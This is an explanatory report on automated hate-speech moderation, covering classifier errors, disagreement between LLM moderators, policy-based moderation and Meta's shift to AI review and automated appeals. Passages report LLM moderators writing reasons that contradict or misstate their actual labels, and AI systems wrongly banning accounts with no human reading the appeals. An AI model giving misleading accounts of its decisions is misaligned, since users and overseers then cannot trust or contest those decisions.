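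Hartmann and a colleague then read roughly 2,000 of the mistakes. Implied hate accounted for 19–28% of misses, depending on the service, and counter-speech for 6–9% of false alarms. They also thought the services had been right in many of these cases. They judged 13% of Perspective's false alarms to be hateful, and at least 7% of each service's misses not to be. Some of the error rate in any such test comes from mistakes in labelling the data.

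Some classifier errors result from the choice of threshold, the score above which text is flagged. On ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate, Perspective scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one 83% of the time, yet it missed 75% of the hateful sentences. It would have caught more of them with a lower threshold. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better guidance on where to set the threshold.

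### The same sentence in seven systems

A platform that buys a moderation system also adopts that system's standard for hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) measured how much these standards vary by giving identical sentences to seven systems. They tested Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

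The researchers tested seven systems on 958,500 hateful sentences that they generated from a template. Each sentence applied a hateful phrase to "all" or "some" members of one of 125 groups, usually followed by a call to act against them. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the systems was above 0.2. The systems agreed most closely when the sentence named its target with a severe slur.

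The raw scores overstate the disagreement, because a score of 0.5 on one system may not mean the same as 0.5 on another. OpenAI's service flags a sentence at about 0.40, and Mistral's at about 0.63. Sentences attacking Christians averaged 0.81 on OpenAI's service and 0.97 on Mistral's, well above both thresholds. Sentences attacking "woke people" averaged 0.42 and 0.94. Mistral's average was still far above its threshold, but OpenAI's was so close that small changes in wording could determine whether a sentence was flagged.

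Neither service is clearly wrong about "woke" people. Being "woke" is not a protected trait under most definitions of hate speech, so a low score could be correct. Some of the study's positive sentences also have more than one defensible score. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99. Fasching and Lelkes treat this as a false positive, but a platform that bans praise of hate groups would want it flagged. When a sentence called people "great" but referred to them with an anti-Black slur, Claude scored it between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's service scored it between 0.02 and 0.14. The scores apparently differed because Claude treated the slur itself as an attack, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the compliment.

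The researchers gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see each model's default, but a platform can supply a definition.

### Moderating from a written policy

Redefining toxicity for Perspective would have required new ratings and retraining. With an LLM, the platform includes its policy in the model's instructions and sends them with each post. The model returns a label and, if prompted, a reason. In an example from *GMP* (2026), a benchmark with changing rules, GPT-5 labelled a post as an attack based on race or nationality and on sexual orientation, and gave the reason that it contained slurs against Black and LGBTQ+ people.

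OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models for classifying content under a supplied policy. Anyone may download and modify them. OpenAI trained the models to reason from the policy to a label, and the platform can read that reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. The chat platform Discord helped develop the models.

Two sample policies from *Alignment Inertia* (2026) show how much a policy's wording can change the outcome. The permissive one removes a post only if it explicitly dehumanises people for a protected trait, and allows slurs without that intent. The strict one removes any slur regardless of intent and requires removal when the model is in doubt. With the same model, the bus comment should stay up under the first policy and come down under the second. A sample policy in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned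 Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) suits the comment even better, because its test is whether the author personally expresses or endorses the harmful behaviour.

This is an improvement for a platform whose rules change often. A moderator who disagrees with a rule can also read it and propose new wording, which nobody could do with Perspective's ratings. But the model still has to apply the rule correctly. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges that traditional classifiers trained on large datasets do better on complex tasks.

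Reclaimed slurs are a hard case for any written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight LLM-based systems, with Perspective for comparison, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement between the systems and these annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. For the anti-Black slur, only one system did better than chance, at 0.04. The models were not new and included GPT-4o. The annotators also had an advantage because they assumed that the author belonged to the targeted group, which a post often does not reveal.

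Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. Labels moved closer to the annotators' for four systems and further away for two. The other two systems did not accept such instructions. One of the four that improved was ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, whose policy now allowed reclaimed language. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It had mostly become more lenient, which helped on this test because it had been flagging too much.

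### Whether the stated reason caused the label

A reason can be convincing without being the cause of the decision. *X-MuTeST* (2026) separates plausibility, which is how believable an explanation is, from faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the way the model decided. Take the comment that people of a certain faith should not be teaching children. Suppose a model gives it a 0.90 probability of being hateful and explains that it would shut a religious group out of a profession. That is an excellent reason, and the way to check it is to change the text:

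- Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the words behind the reason are deleted. If the score without "should not be teaching children" is still 0.86, the drop is only 0.04, and those words hardly mattered.
- Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. If they score 0.30 alone, the drop is 0.60, and they could not have produced the label by themselves.

In this invented case, the model reacted to the mention of the faith. It chose the right label and gave a good reason for it, but it would probably also flag a harmless remark about the same believers running a bakery. A user or moderator who saw only the written reason would not know to expect that mistake.

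The order of the output also matters. An LLM writes its answer one piece at a time, so a reason written after the label cannot have influenced the label. Asking for the reason first lets it influence the label but does not guarantee that it will. *SMARTER* reproduces a case in which a model explained that a post demeaned gay people and met the definition of hate speech, and then labelled it "Normal".

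Another reason for doubt is that adding definitions to the instructions in Chance and Chang's experiment changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models used the vocabulary of the definitions to justify both labels. "Reclamatory", a word from the new instructions, became one of the most distinctive terms in explanations of why a slur was *not* reclaimed. Before the change, the explanations had more often referred to features of the post, such as emoji and hashtags.

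Language models can also write fluent explanations for wrong decisions. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), human evaluators rated explanations from Claude and from Llama-based models. They gave explanations of incorrect labels lower marks for content but still found them acceptably fluent. Some of these explanations also exaggerated how toxic the text was. Users therefore cannot judge a removal decision by how well the notice is written.

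Because gpt-oss-safeguard shows its reasoning, contradictions like the one in *SMARTER* are easier to spot. Testing whether the reasoning determines the label would still require changing the post or the policy and checking whether the label changes as the reasoning implies. Most explanations in this field do not meet that standard. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes them as either produced after the fact or focused on individual words.

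### Performance across languages

HateCheck originally covered only English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten languages, leaving out reclaimed slurs because most had no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies the method to less-resourced languages of Southeast Asia. A classifier can do well on HateCheck's test sentences but poorly on real posts. In the HateDay study, Perspective's average precision in Arabic was 89.6% on the HateCheck sentences and 10.2% on ordinary tweets.

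On those tweets, the best system for each language averaged 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The 2026 study again found particularly poor performance outside the European languages. English was an exception, scoring 10.1%, level with Arabic and far below French (37.7%) and Spanish (34.1%), even though it has the most training data. Hateful tweets were rarer in English than in some of the other languages, which lowers this measure.

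Tonneau and colleagues examined whether training data could explain performance. Across the twelve languages and countries in HateDay, performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data, but it did correlate (0.76) with how closely the groups covered by existing datasets matched the groups that people attacked on Twitter. Twelve is a small number of cases, and some samples contained very few hateful tweets (31 for Kenya). If the pattern holds, a small dataset covering locally targeted groups could be more useful than a large translated one.

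Poor detection also means more work for reviewers. In the 2026 simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, while Arabic required at least ten times as many, partly because there were far more Arabic tweets. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese went practically unmoderated. Spanish was among the languages classifiers handled best, so better software alone would not have protected its speakers.

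Some languages have no specialised tool. Perspective does not support Urdu, according to *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), so that study had to rely on general language models. LLMs accept text in far more languages, but this does not show that they moderate it well. In *Explain the Flag*, the models raised more false alarms in Greek than in English or French, and evaluators rated their Greek explanations lower. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in several languages, but only as a chatbot, and cautions in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* that the results do not directly measure how well the model classifies posts under a policy.

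## Meta's automated enforcement against hate speech

Outsiders cannot run a test like HateCheck on the classifiers behind Facebook and Instagram. Public knowledge of them comes from Meta's own reports, leaked documents and users who have lost posts or accounts. Meta expanded automated detection of hate speech for years, cut it back in January 2025, and in 2026 began giving much of its human reviewers' work to language models.

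### Growth and the leaked documents

Facebook's main evidence of progress was its proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that its own systems had found. Instagram's rate started lower but caught up quickly. AdExchanger reported that it rose from 44.5% to 84.2% between the first and second quarters of 2020, while the number of hateful Instagram posts the company acted on rose from about 808,000 to 3.3 million.

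Later that year Facebook began publishing the prevalence of hate speech, an estimate that also covers undetected content. Prevalence is the share of content views that include rule-breaking material. Culliford, writing for Reuters, reported the first figure as 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. Because prevalence counts views, one hateful post seen by a million people adds as much as 100,000 posts seen by ten people each.

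A platform-wide average reveals little about enforcement in any one language. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal documents that described large gaps between languages. In Afghanistan, according to The Inverell Times, Facebook had no bank of local slurs and hate-speech terms, so it could not build filters for the worst posts. It also had not translated its hate-speech pages into Dari or Pashto.

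Facebook took down harmless Arabic posts as terrorist content and left hateful ones up because its software and reviewers both struggled with the dialects. An internal study quoted in *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* called Arabic "a family of languages", many of them mutually incomprehensible. Most of the reviewers were Moroccan, and a Moroccan reading a post in Iraqi dialect could easily miss an insult or mistake a joke for a threat.

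The best-known figure from these documents is 77%, but sources disagree about whose errors it measures. The Inverell Times reports that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) attributes the mistakes to algorithms. Either way, the figure is an error rate for terrorist content, not hate speech. Facebook also found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed, according to Arab News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). Like any reversal rate, this figure excludes takedowns that users didn't appeal.

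### January 2025

By the end of 2024, Meta's own executives were complaining about over-removal. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs, wrote that "our error rates are too high", in a post quoted by The National News Desk. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten may have broken no rule. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks and combines all other policies, so the rate for hate speech alone could be higher or lower.

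In January 2025 Meta began relying more on users' reports to find less severe violations, a category that now largely included hateful posts. Its automated systems would keep searching for illegal and severe material, such as terrorism and child exploitation. Meta also turned off some systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It began using language models for a second assessment of some posts.

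Relying on reports works best when someone who objects to a post sees it. The earlier comment that people of a certain faith should not be teaching children would probably attract a report within the hour if it appeared under a newspaper article, but might never get one in a private group whose members all agree with it.

Meta loosened the rules at the same time. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in a post reproduced by Tech Policy Press that the company was dropping restrictions on topics like immigration and gender identity. He argued that people should be able to say on Facebook what they can say on television or in Congress. According to 404 Media, which saw leaked internal conversations, the new rules let users call gay people "mentally ill" and immigrants "trash".

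FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed the changes as close to what it had proposed. EFF supported less automated flagging and more staff for appeals, but condemned the new permission for anti-LGBTQ+ speech. EFF's position is consistent, because Meta could have raised its enforcement thresholds without changing what counts as hateful.

### Removals, mistakes and prevalence

Meta's enforcement against hate speech fell quickly. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018. eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives 7.4 million for the same quarter of 2024, but says both figures include Instagram. Across a range of policies, Meta's systems also found a smaller share of the content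 before users reported it, and users appealed less and won back fewer posts.

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. In August, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Engadget noted that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the first figure. A company can also reduce its mistakes by removing less content, even if its classifiers do not improve. If 15% of removals are wrong both before and after the change, cutting removals from 7.4 million to 3.4 million reduces wrongful ones from about 1.1 million to about 510,000. SMEX, a digital-rights group in the Middle East, similarly objected that Meta was making fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations.

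The share of removals that are wrong is harder to reduce in this way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at about one in ten worldwide, the low end of the company's estimate for December 2024, so the true improvement could be anything from almost nothing to a halving. Mistakes can also increase sharply without a policy change. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period".

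Meta's prevalence figures may not show whether these changes exposed users to more hate speech, because Meta measures prevalence against its current rules. Once the rules allow a user to call immigrants "trash", views of that post no longer count. Meta has reported since early 2025 that prevalence stayed stable in most areas, and no report through the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, lists hateful conduct as an exception. Prevalence could stay level even if users saw more of what the old rules banned.

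The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, reached a very different result. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million comments on Facebook posts by US lawmakers, from the six months before the changes and the six months after. An AI system then picked out those that probably broke Meta's rules. According to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, it found:

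| Comments likely to break Meta's rules | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Violence and incitement | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

The team applied Meta's current, looser rules to both periods, so the change of rules cannot explain the rise. Classifier error probably explains some of the total. Wrongly flagging one harmless comment in a thousand would account for about 8,000 of the 36,900 comments counted as hateful. But false alarms could produce a fourfold increase only if the number or kind of harmless comments had changed a great deal between the two periods.

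That is possible, because the second period began as a new president took office, and people may have commented more on politicians' posts. The researchers pointed to both greater exposure to political content and the looser policies, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. A Meta spokesperson replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not risen during 2025. Both findings can be true, because lawmakers' comment sections are a tiny part of Facebook. Lawmakers could see abuse in their comments quadruple while the average over all views barely changed.

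### Two complaints and one threshold

Meta faces complaints that it removes too much content and that it leaves too much up. The first complaint comes from Arabic-speaking journalists, free-speech groups and, in 2025, Meta itself. The second comes from groups like CCDH and sometimes from the Oversight Board, which overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake video containing hate speech against refugees. Both complaints can be accurate about the same classifier, although people often present them as opposing political views and some of the people making them do want opposite things.

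In the earlier example of a million posts, raising the threshold cut wrongful removals from 9,900 to 990 but left up 3,000 more hateful posts. A platform that made this change could truthfully announce that it had cut wrongful removals by 90%, even though it now gave less protection to the people those 3,000 posts attack.

Meta reported that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose in the second quarter of 2025 "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes", and it took further measures to reduce it. This content falls under a different policy from hateful conduct, but Meta was applying the same general programme to both.

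Human review of borderline posts would ease the trade-off, but in 2026 Meta moved the other way and began to cut its reviewers.

### The move to AI review

Meta had been testing language models for some time, and by early 2025 it was using them to clear posts from reviewers' queues when they were highly confident that a post broke no rule. This use can leave a violating post up but can't wrongly remove one. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years more advanced AI systems would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, once they consistently did better than existing methods. The company would also rely less on outside vendors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

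In early results, Meta's new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta gave no result for hate speech, where a reviewer more often has to work out who is speaking and what they mean. Reviewers need less of that context to spot a fake shop with a suspicious web address.

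Within months, in May, Meta announced that it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some on the teams that handle abuse and safety, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. By June, language models covered about half of review requests, and people familiar with the switch expected it to save billions of dollars a year, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 凤凰网科技.

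### Suspended accounts and automated appeals

In July the *New York Times* reported on users who had lost whole accounts and could not reach a person to get them back. Constantin (2026) recounts several of these cases in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over "fraud and deception". Hanson appealed, but a week later an automated process rejected her appeal, and she was told she could not request another review.

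Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until a newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

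Meta answered that its older tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts that the *Times* asked about. That is a fair defence of the new models but a weaker defence of its appeals process. Hanson had also complained that nobody seemed to have read her appeal, and in the month of her ban Meta had promised that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts.

A case from September suggests that the problem continued. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), citing Canadian news coverage, reports that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and barred her from appealing again. The company told her that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules" but never said which rule. After that, she could reach only chatbots. Meta's binding commitments to the European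 Commission on appeals do not help users in Canada.

Hanson and Rodney lost their accounts on grounds other than hate speech, and Ault never learned the grounds in her case. Three cases are too few to show how often such mistakes happen. The cases are still relevant to hate-speech enforcement, because authors can supply missing context on appeal only if they know what they are accused of and someone reads their reply.

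Some mistaken restrictions had political consequences. In the autumn of 2026 Meta restricted accounts belonging to No Kings, a US protest coalition, a Senate candidate in Florida, and the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Each time it blamed errors in its systems, Wallace reports. Restoring a campaign's page after the vote would be of little use to the campaign. Not every takedown in these weeks was a mistake, however. Of the wider restrictions on accounts supporting Lula, Meta said that most complied with court orders or electoral rules, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in WorldbyStorm (2026), in *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?*

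That report, published on 25 November, also drew on interviews with Meta employees. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Others said the AI systems had trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Even people who knew someone at Meta now struggled to reach anyone who could help, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. These accounts are anonymous and come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, but few others can see the mistakes from inside the company.

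### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta told the *Guardian*, as it had said in July, that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. If both figures hold for hate speech, they are good news for the people it targets, but whether they also benefit people whose harmless posts Meta removes depends on what the company counts as a mistake.

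Suppose human reviewers go through 10,000 posts, of which 3,000 break the rules. They find 2,000 of these and wrongly remove 400 harmless posts. If "mistakes" covers misses as well as wrongful removals, an AI system could match Meta's claim like this:

| | Human reviewers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 800 |
| Harmless posts removed | 400 | 418 |
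| All mistakes | 1,400 | 1,218 |

Meta's figures of 10% more violations found and 13% fewer mistakes could mean that the AI removes either more or fewer harmless posts than the humans did. In this example, it removes 18 more if "mistakes" includes missed violations, but the total falls from 400 to 348 if "mistakes" means only wrongful removals.

The mix of posts in the test also matters. Spam and scams are plentiful and often easy to recognise, so a test made up mostly of them could produce a good average even if the system did worse than people on reclaimed slurs. The March results give some reason to suspect that the gains are uneven. The system doubled detection of sexual solicitation and cut mistakes there by over 60%. If its overall gains are 10% and 13%, it must have improved far less elsewhere, unless the two tests differed in some other way.

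Someone also had to decide which answers were correct, which is easy for a fake login page but harder for hate speech. The trained native speakers who labelled tweets for Tonneau and colleagues agreed only moderately, and members of targeted communities often interpret a slur differently from how moderation systems classify it. A panel of Meta's policy experts would be a reasonable judge of whether a decision followed Meta's rules. Using another language model as the standard would be a poor choice, because if both models had the same blind spot, the test would count their shared errors as correct. Meta has said that it is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, so that figure could have the same problem.

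Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but an average can hide large differences between languages. For example, human reviewers might make 100 mistakes, 90 in English and 10 in all other languages. If the AI made 20% fewer in English and 50% more in the others, it would make 72 and 15. The total would fall by 13%, to 87, even though Arabic speakers would be worse off.

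## How people react when their own posts are removed

When a platform removes a user's post, it may change her opinion of the platform and what she posts there. Researchers use surveys to find out whether she understood the removal, thought it was fair and intends to post again. They use activity logs to check whether she did post again and whether moderators removed that post too. A user whose later posts all stay up may have come to agree with the rule, or she may resent it and fear losing her account.

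Most studies of moderated users draw on Reddit, where researchers can see which posts moderators removed and often why. Volunteers run its communities, called subreddits, and each has its own rules. These studies are less useful for understanding hate speech moderation because a typical Reddit removal is for a badly formatted title or an account that is too new.

### Guessing at the reason

People who don't know why a post was removed tend to form their own informal explanations, which researchers call folk theories. West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, surveyed 519 moderated users about their theories and how they sought redress. She argues for a system that teaches users instead of punishing them.

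Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, read 380 reports that users had sent to Onlinecensorship.org, an advocacy site, between November 2015 and August 2017. Most concerned Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. In 108 reports, the user could not tell which post or action had triggered the penalty, and only 190 users were confident that they understood what the platform had done. The sample includes only users aggrieved enough to submit a report, so these proportions can't be generalized to all moderated users.

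One report came from the Australian owner of a Facebook page with many contributors. Facebook suspended the whole page because one post contained "malicious or misleading content", but did not identify the post. The owner guessed that it was either one about authoritarianism in American politics or one about China's plans for a global power grid, and concluded that the suspension was political. When the owner offered to delete the offending post, Facebook replied that the page was ineligible to return, and still did not identify it.

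Some users investigated for themselves. The owner of an organic farm shop believed that Twitter was hiding the shop's tweets because it had criticised Hillary Clinton and brands that use genetically modified ingredients. The owner opened the account in Tor, a browser that can make a user appear to be in another country, and found tweets that were missing from the ordinary view. Suzor and colleagues could not verify this, but thought that if it was true, Twitter was most likely withholding the tweets in certain countries. Because Twitter had sent no notice, the owner was left to suspect politics or commercial pressure.

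Shadowbanning means hiding someone's posts without telling them. Seventeen of the 380 users suspected it, or suspected that the platform had gone further than it admitted. Some platforms do shadowban, partly to stop spammers from noticing and opening new accounts. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) describes a little-known subreddit, r/ShadowBan, where a bot tells people who post whether Reddit has shadowbanned them and which of their recent posts have been removed.

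A wrong guess about why a post was removed can also spoil an appeal. Suppose the woman who posted about the abuse on the bus thinks an acquaintance reported her, when a classifier flagged the slur. She may write her appeal about the acquaintance and never mention that she was quoting someone else.

### A survey within hours of the removal

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues sought out people who had not volunteered a grievance. They wrote a script that sampled 10,000 recent Reddit submissions, waited three hours, and messaged the users whose submissions moderators had removed. They repeated this for a week. About 8% of those contacted responded, which left 907 usable answers. Four in five respondents were male and more than half were under 25.

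Of the respondents, 24% agreed that the removal was fair and 60% disagreed. Even so, 43% thought they would probably post in the same subreddit again, while 34% thought they probably wouldn't. When respondents described the experience in their own words, 37% wrote that they did not understand why their post was removed, 18% accepted the decision, 12% were indifferent, and only 4% complained about automated tools.

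Of the respondents, 42% did not know their post had been removed until they received the survey invitation. Reddit did not automatically notify users of removals, and they could still see the removed post on their own profile. The survey therefore recorded these respondents' first reactions, which could have been angrier than their answers would have been a week later.

Jhaver and colleagues used regression to find which circumstances went with kinder judgements, after adjusting for age, education, gender and history on Reddit. A coefficient of 0 in the table would mean no relationship, and a negative one means that people gave lower ratings:

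| Circumstance | Thought the removal fair | Expected to post again |
|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Had expected the removal | +0.33 | +0.08 |
| Had noticed the removal before the survey | +0.27 | no clear link |
| Found the rules clear | +0.17 | +0.22 |
| Had spent longer on the post | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Had read the rules before posting | −0.31 | no clear link |

The figures come from several models fitted to different groups of respondents, so small differences between rows mean little. The last row, however, contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that people who read the guidelines were more likely to find a removal fair. In the regression, they were less likely to. Someone who read the guidelines and thought she had complied has better grounds for complaint than someone who never looked at them and can easily believe she broke one. Several respondents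 described having read the guidelines and thinking they had complied. Angry people may also have overstated how carefully they had read.

Of the 360 respondents who received an explanation, about half thought it came from a bot, a fifth thought it came from a person, and the rest were unsure. Their belief about the source was not significantly related to how fair they found the removal or whether they planned to post again. Jhaver and colleagues suggest this is because human moderators on Reddit often paste in prewritten messages too. Explanations that contained something the user had not known did raise fairness ratings.

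### Explanations and later behaviour

People's stated intention to post again is weak evidence of whether they will. In a companion study of behaviour, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received a reason for a removal had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over explanations from bots.

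The abstract describes explanations as reducing later removals, but the data show an association. Moderators choose which removals to explain, and they may well choose the ones where the author was likely to improve anyway. Suppose that there are 100 formatting mistakes and 100 insults, and that moderators explain 80 of the mistakes but only 20 of the insults. Suppose also that explanations have no effect at all: 10% of the people who made a formatting mistake lose another post, as do 40% of the people who posted an insult. Then:

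- among the 100 people who got an explanation, 8 + 8 = 16 lose another post;
- among the 100 who got none, 2 + 32 = 34 do.

Explanations could appear to halve later removals even if they had no effect. Moderators may be more likely to explain a removal when they think the user made an honest mistake, and a regression can't adjust for that impression as it can for recorded data such as the user's earlier activity. Subreddits that explain removals may also have clearer rules or more patient moderators, and users who leave in disgust have no later posts to remove.

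Explanations also vary widely in quality. *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a thread on the support site of the forum software Discourse, discusses the study. One participant wanted removal notices to give reasons that an author could act on. Another replied that the notices already stated the type of flag, for example "inappropriate". A third imagined the author's answer: "Whaddya mean, inappropriate?!" The title of a study of moderated content creators, *Defaulting to boilerplate answers, they didn't engage in a genuine conversation*, expresses a similar frustration.

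More recent work on Reddit has similar findings to the 2019 study and the same weakness. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports on research by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, who followed about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and get more upvotes, and the pattern was stronger for those who were given an explanation or guidelines. The data predate Reddit's restrictions on the service that supplied them.

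Reddit moderators often explain removals publicly. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) studied people who had commented in an r/AskReddit or r/science thread where a moderator explained a removal in June 2022. They compared these bystanders over the following months with similar users who had not commented in such a thread. The bystanders posted more and interacted more with others. The quality of their posts did not improve significantly, so there is little sign that they learned the rules, though Shan and Qiu found that users seemed to learn from other people's removals.

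The increase in posting may also partly reflect how the groups were chosen. The researchers could not see who read an explanation, so they counted everyone who commented in the thread as bystanders. Every bystander was therefore active on the day in question, whereas comparison users needed only to have posted once in the previous six months and might already have stopped posting. Matching users on past activity reduces this problem but may not remove it.

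### Just above and just below Facebook's threshold

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used Facebook's ordinary records to approximate an experiment that would be hard to defend, randomly leaving some threats online. Their data covered 412 million public comments in English by adult users in the United States, from June to August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta.

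The classifier in this study detects violence and incitement, not hate speech. If a comment scores above one threshold, Facebook hides it from readers unless they change their settings to show all comments. If it scores above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes it and sends the author a warning.

If the higher threshold is 0.90, a comment that scores 0.901 is hardly different from one that scores 0.899, and their authors are also similar on average. If authors just above the threshold then behave differently from those just below it, deletion is the likely cause. For this method, called regression discontinuity, the researchers used comments within 0.05 of the threshold and gave the closest ones the most weight.

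The threshold does not decide every case. User reports can lead Facebook to delete a comment below it, and other systems can spare a comment above it. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the method, which corrects for the comments that the threshold did not affect:

effect of deletion = (jump in later behaviour at the threshold) / (jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold).

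In an invented example, Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the line and 70% of those just above it, a difference of 50 percentage points. Over the next week, authors just below the line have an average of 0.30 further comments hidden or deleted, and authors just above it have 0.25. The difference is −0.05, but crossing the line changed whether the original comment was deleted for only half the authors. Dividing −0.05 by 0.5 gives an effect of −0.10 further comments per author in that half.

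The study's actual estimates for people with no recent violations, and for threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, were:

| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Author's comments in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| Author's comments that Facebook hid or deleted in those 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Later comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Later comments in the thread that Facebook hid or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 |

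In the first week, people whose comments were deleted commented about a third less, but the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted fell by about half, so the comments they did write were also less likely to cross a threshold for action. After 28 days, the estimated drop in commenting had shrunk to 2.0 comments, which was not statistically significant, while the drop in hidden or deleted comments was still clear at 0.19. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The evidence that it didn't deter commenting is weaker, because the 28-day estimate is compatible with anything from ten fewer comments to six more.

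Deletion also affected people whose own comments had not been removed. In shorter threads, most of the fall in rule-breaking came from other participants, presumably because they no longer had a threat to answer. Longer threads showed no clear change. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) had earlier studied removals by human moderators on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues consider their own results for people whose comments were deleted broadly consistent with that work.

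Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behaviour. Comments just below the deletion threshold are usually hidden already, so the study measures only what deletion adds to hiding, and the full effect of deletion could be larger. Users whose comments were deleted also received a warning, so the study cannot separate the effect of the deletion from that of the warning. This matters because a platform could send warnings without deleting anything.

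A bigger difficulty is that Facebook's own systems measured rule-breaking. A user who learned to phrase threats in a way the software missed would appear to have reformed. So would a user who lost a comment joking about killing her brother and then stopped making jokes. The researchers did not check which of the deleted comments really broke the rule, and wrongful removals are likely to be common near a threshold, where the classifier's confidence is lower than at the top of its scale. "Adherence" in the paper's title means that Facebook intervened less often. Only a survey could have established whether users thought the deletions were fair.

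### Bots, human moderators and people who go quiet

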